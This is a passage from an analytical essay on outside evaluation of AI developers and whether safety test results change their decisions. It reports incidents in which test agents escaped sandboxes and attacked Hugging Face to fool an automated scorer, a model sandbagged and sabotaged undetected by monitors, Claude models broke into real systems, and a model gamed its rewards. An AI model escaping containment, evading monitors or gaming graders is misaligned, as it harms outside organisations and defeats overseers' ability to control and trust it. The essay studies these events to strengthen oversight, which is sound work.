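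Goodfire has the weakest claim to be an outside evaluator. Thezvi thought its role looked like contract work, and mentioned a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work might make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from giving the public an independent opinion.

Thezvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible evaluators, and hoped the pilots would lead to something closer to the promise. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators on the companies' terms will make those terms seem normal. In early 2027, OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment with broader access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Thezvi's hope will look more reasonable if access does widen, but Kalkar and colleagues will have been right if other companies copy the first version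 and stop there.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues think companies should pay for evaluations but shouldn't choose the evaluators. They compare current practice to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their investments, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors trusted ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

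One proposal would create a fund, paid for by compulsory fees, whose managers would assign qualified evaluators to companies. If an evaluator and a company disagreed about access, an arbitrator would decide. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't get a better result by withholding information. The company would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators had tested, the overall result and its limits.

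They also object to the emphasis on the few companies that build the most powerful models. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an outside evaluation. When Michigan's auditors asked the state unemployment agency for data about an automated system, the agency, which relied on its software supplier, couldn't provide complete and timely information.

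Kalkar and colleagues admit that most of what their plan needs doesn't exist, including accepted methods and a way to certify evaluators. The pool of candidate evaluators is small and has close social ties to the companies' staff. Compulsory fees would not fix that, and a fund that had to spend its money quickly might pay for checklists. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, runs Humane Intelligence, which could benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

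Evaluators can also depend on other evaluators. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use ideas from science and technology studies to ask who controls the computers, money, data and access that an evaluation needs. They examine twelve evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labeled material in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models, and its tasks were scored with tools designed elsewhere. The automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues say the way the institutes divided the work doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated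 the test by itself.

Scarcity doesn't fully explain this, because Canada, a rich country, also had no recorded role in running models. Neither the Kenyan nor the Canadian record shows whether the institute wanted a larger role. Among the African projects, teams that designed their own tests but didn't fully control the resources for running them never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, it is a reason for caution about reports that list many participating institutes, because some may have had no way to disagree with the reported result.

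### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states that Kalkar and colleagues reviewed in October 2026. Its law, SB 315, enacted in July, will require large developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't name a body to decide which auditors qualify.

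Most other measures leave companies free to refuse outside evaluation. A law California passed in September lets evaluators earn official recognition but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. A bill in Congress would require assessments of the largest developers twice a year, but it was still a proposal in October. In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

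Under the Illinois law, developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but they will still hire the auditor and presumably pay it. According to the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the law. That section also requires the developer to publish a plan describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. An auditor could therefore end up mainly checking whether the company has the right documents, which is what Michael Power worried about, and a company with a modest plan might pass easily. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors judge companies against the industry's best practices, but someone would first have to decide what those are.

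## Do test results change what companies do?

Safety tests protect the public only if a bad result can change a company's plans, even if an auditor can confirm that the company ran every test it promised. None of the six red-team exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 had stopped a release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or paused work after bad test results. OpenAI's slowdown in August may have been the first public example of a leading developer holding back a model because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

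The companies announced most of these decisions themselves, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed in September.

| Result or incident | Decision | Who made it public | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests in August suggested that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity | It delayed parts of the work, then released the model with its strongest hacking functions restricted | OpenAI | The restrictions, but few of the tests |
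| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July | It paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI its own role and the pause | The break-in, but not the pause |
| Anthropic found in July that its models had attacked real organizations during tests | It stopped its hacking tests and later paused some training | Anthropic | Some of the attacks, but not the extent of the pauses |
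| An OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction during training in September | It paused tool-using work with its most capable models | OpenAI | Very little |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits in OpenAI's tests | It shelved the release planned for October | The Wall Street Journal | Whether the model came out, but not the tests |

### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, requires stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical, both during development and before release. Astra was the first model to get that rating. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Much of that work was still on hold eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical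 capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions.

The test results therefore changed who could use the model, and probably when, but not whether OpenAI released it. Outsiders can't measure any delay, because OpenAI didn't give its original release date in these announcements. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough.

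The computing power and time OpenAI spent on safeguards are better evidence that it took the rating seriously than the rating itself, since calling a model dangerously good at hacking could also be a way to advertise it. OpenAI said its new monitoring system used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, and that meeting the new standards had delayed its research. These are OpenAI's own claims too, but a company that only wanted publicity could have got it with less computing power and delay.

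OpenAI also released Astra despite finding weaknesses in its monitoring, one of the safeguards it relied on for the release. When instructed to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes get away with sabotage, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. In one of those other tests, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from a hacking test and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This defense is reasonable if the tests of Astra's behavior are accurate, but it is harder to be sure they are when a model can underperform on purpose without being detected.

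GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a test stopping a release, because nobody has reported that the model harmed an outsider first. Public evidence is thin, though, partly because companies usually don't publish system cards for models they hold back.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on released products, to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a closed environment to keep them off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some may have no solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents kept trying, found ways onto the internet, and left one another messages through a shared internal system. They got into Hugging Face's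 servers between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI later reported that it had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after the shared system had failed under the agents' activity, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

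Staff had responded to what they found, but mostly by repairing the damage. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen it more than five weeks earlier. Vaughan described NASA engineers who repeatedly reviewed the same damage and accepted it. At OpenAI, the information seems not to have reached the people who needed it. During a hacking test, it is also easy to dismiss a hacking alert as part of the test.

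OpenAI did not know of the break-in for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI then halted work in the research clusters where its leading models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It paused trial-and-error training of the latest models it meant to release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in, Fortune (2026) reported. The earlier warnings had led to repairs and a restart within days, so the harm to another company probably prompted the longer pause. But OpenAI also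 cited early evidence about Astra's abilities, so the break-in may not explain the whole slowdown.

METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly earned. OpenAI added that its own scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack didn't help them.

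OpenAI had limited the inquiry to July 7–13 and, according to Redwood Research, to seven agreed questions. That period excluded the June 27 decision to let the test continue and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators also couldn't question the model involved. METR (2026) explains that it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming the report's claims was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI's account is therefore the only one available of why staff let the test continue.

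Regulators have added little. European law requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never marketed the model that did most of the damage. The Alabama attorney general's subpoena may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the subpoena in August, along with Meta's statement that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

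### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own hacking tests within two days, on July 23. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day after seeing signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in all, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

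An outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the environment where this happened. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before it published its account.

Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests of unreleased models after setting new conditions for the testers. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still on hold when it described the changes on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August, possibly during the pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The pause and the statement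 could be consistent, since a company can pause some training exercises without slowing its overall schedule.

Anthropic's explanation of the attacks changed too. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had thought the real targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and said it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

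A much wider search, covering about 481 million records, found no other attacks as serious as these except a fourth that Anthropic had found in August. The fourth attack happened in January, so for about seven months Anthropic made decisions without knowing that a model under test had broken into real systems. Anthropic has since given METR wider terms for an investigation than METR had at OpenAI. METR will initially get eight weeks and records from outside the period of the attacks, and employees may share confidential information with it.

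Anthropic had made other decisions that year that were not prompted by harm to an outsider. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty. These are good examples of test results changing a company's work, but they were much smaller sacrifices than shelving a model, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

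### Written promises to stop

In the same month that it discarded those three days of training, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out those safeguards, until version 3 took effect on February 24. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

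The usual argument for such a change is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. In line with this argument, Anthropic called in its August post for a way of slowing down that the whole industry would adopt and that others could verify. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so a policy that depends on one would be weakest when companies were under the most pressure to rush. Anthropic still paused some tests and training that summer, which shows that a company can stop without a pledge, though a pledge gives outsiders something to compare its behavior with.

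In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed how much twelve developers had promised. They did the work at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, such as an amount of economic damage or a number of deaths.

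A company got 0% on a criterion if its policy didn't mention the subject and 100% if the provision was exemplary. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
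| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%. The last column gives the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. The typical company could triple its score this way.

Most of the developers used phrases such as "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. xAI's draft policy set specific limits on dangerous abilities, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4 exceeds the draft's limits in hacking tests. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that the test results caused the change, but outsiders can no longer use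 those limits to argue that xAI should have acted.

The scores rate companies' written policies rather than their behavior. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by promising a badly designed test or by making promises it didn't keep, and that a careful company that published little could score badly. The scores also depend on what the raters count. Meta got 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, another rating project, which looked beyond the written policies. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

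Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, and both announced pauses in 2026. This fits the idea that firmer promises lead to action, but both companies had also just had embarrassing incidents, and two companies are too few to separate the explanations. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it covers its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its pledge. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed to go beyond its framework.

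California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider" something.

### The findings that companies overrule

The public learns about a delay when a company announces it or a journalist finds out. It rarely learns when managers overrule a finding, so it can't tell how often testing changes a decision. Suppose testers recommend five delays at one company and 40 at another, and managers at each company agree to four. If both companies announce only their delays, they look equally careful, although the first followed its testers' advice 80% of the time and the second 10%.

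Companies may also hide decisions that would make them look good. Anthropic's freeze in April was a serious interruption, but not a public pause like the one OpenAI announced in August. Other companies may have quietly abandoned models because of bad test results. Counting announcements could therefore understate testing's influence as well as exaggerate it.

A few overruled warnings became public, mostly after something went wrong. OpenAI described the June 27 advice in its report on the break-in. In explaining its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, which left flawed training exercises in use for longer. The Chinese contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win could speak because his interviewers kept him anonymous.

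Even when a company announces a pause, outsiders may not know which finding led to it. In late September, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to September 20, when an agent in training got around an internet restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Stopping after one agent contacted a chatbot would mean a much lower threshold for pausing than waiting until agents had probed government systems.

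METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A log would be more useful for judging decisions if it also recorded what testers recommended, who made the decision and what the company did. A company could keep the details secret and publish only how many recommendations it accepted and rejected. Embedded evaluators could check those totals if their contracts gave them access to the rejected recommendations.
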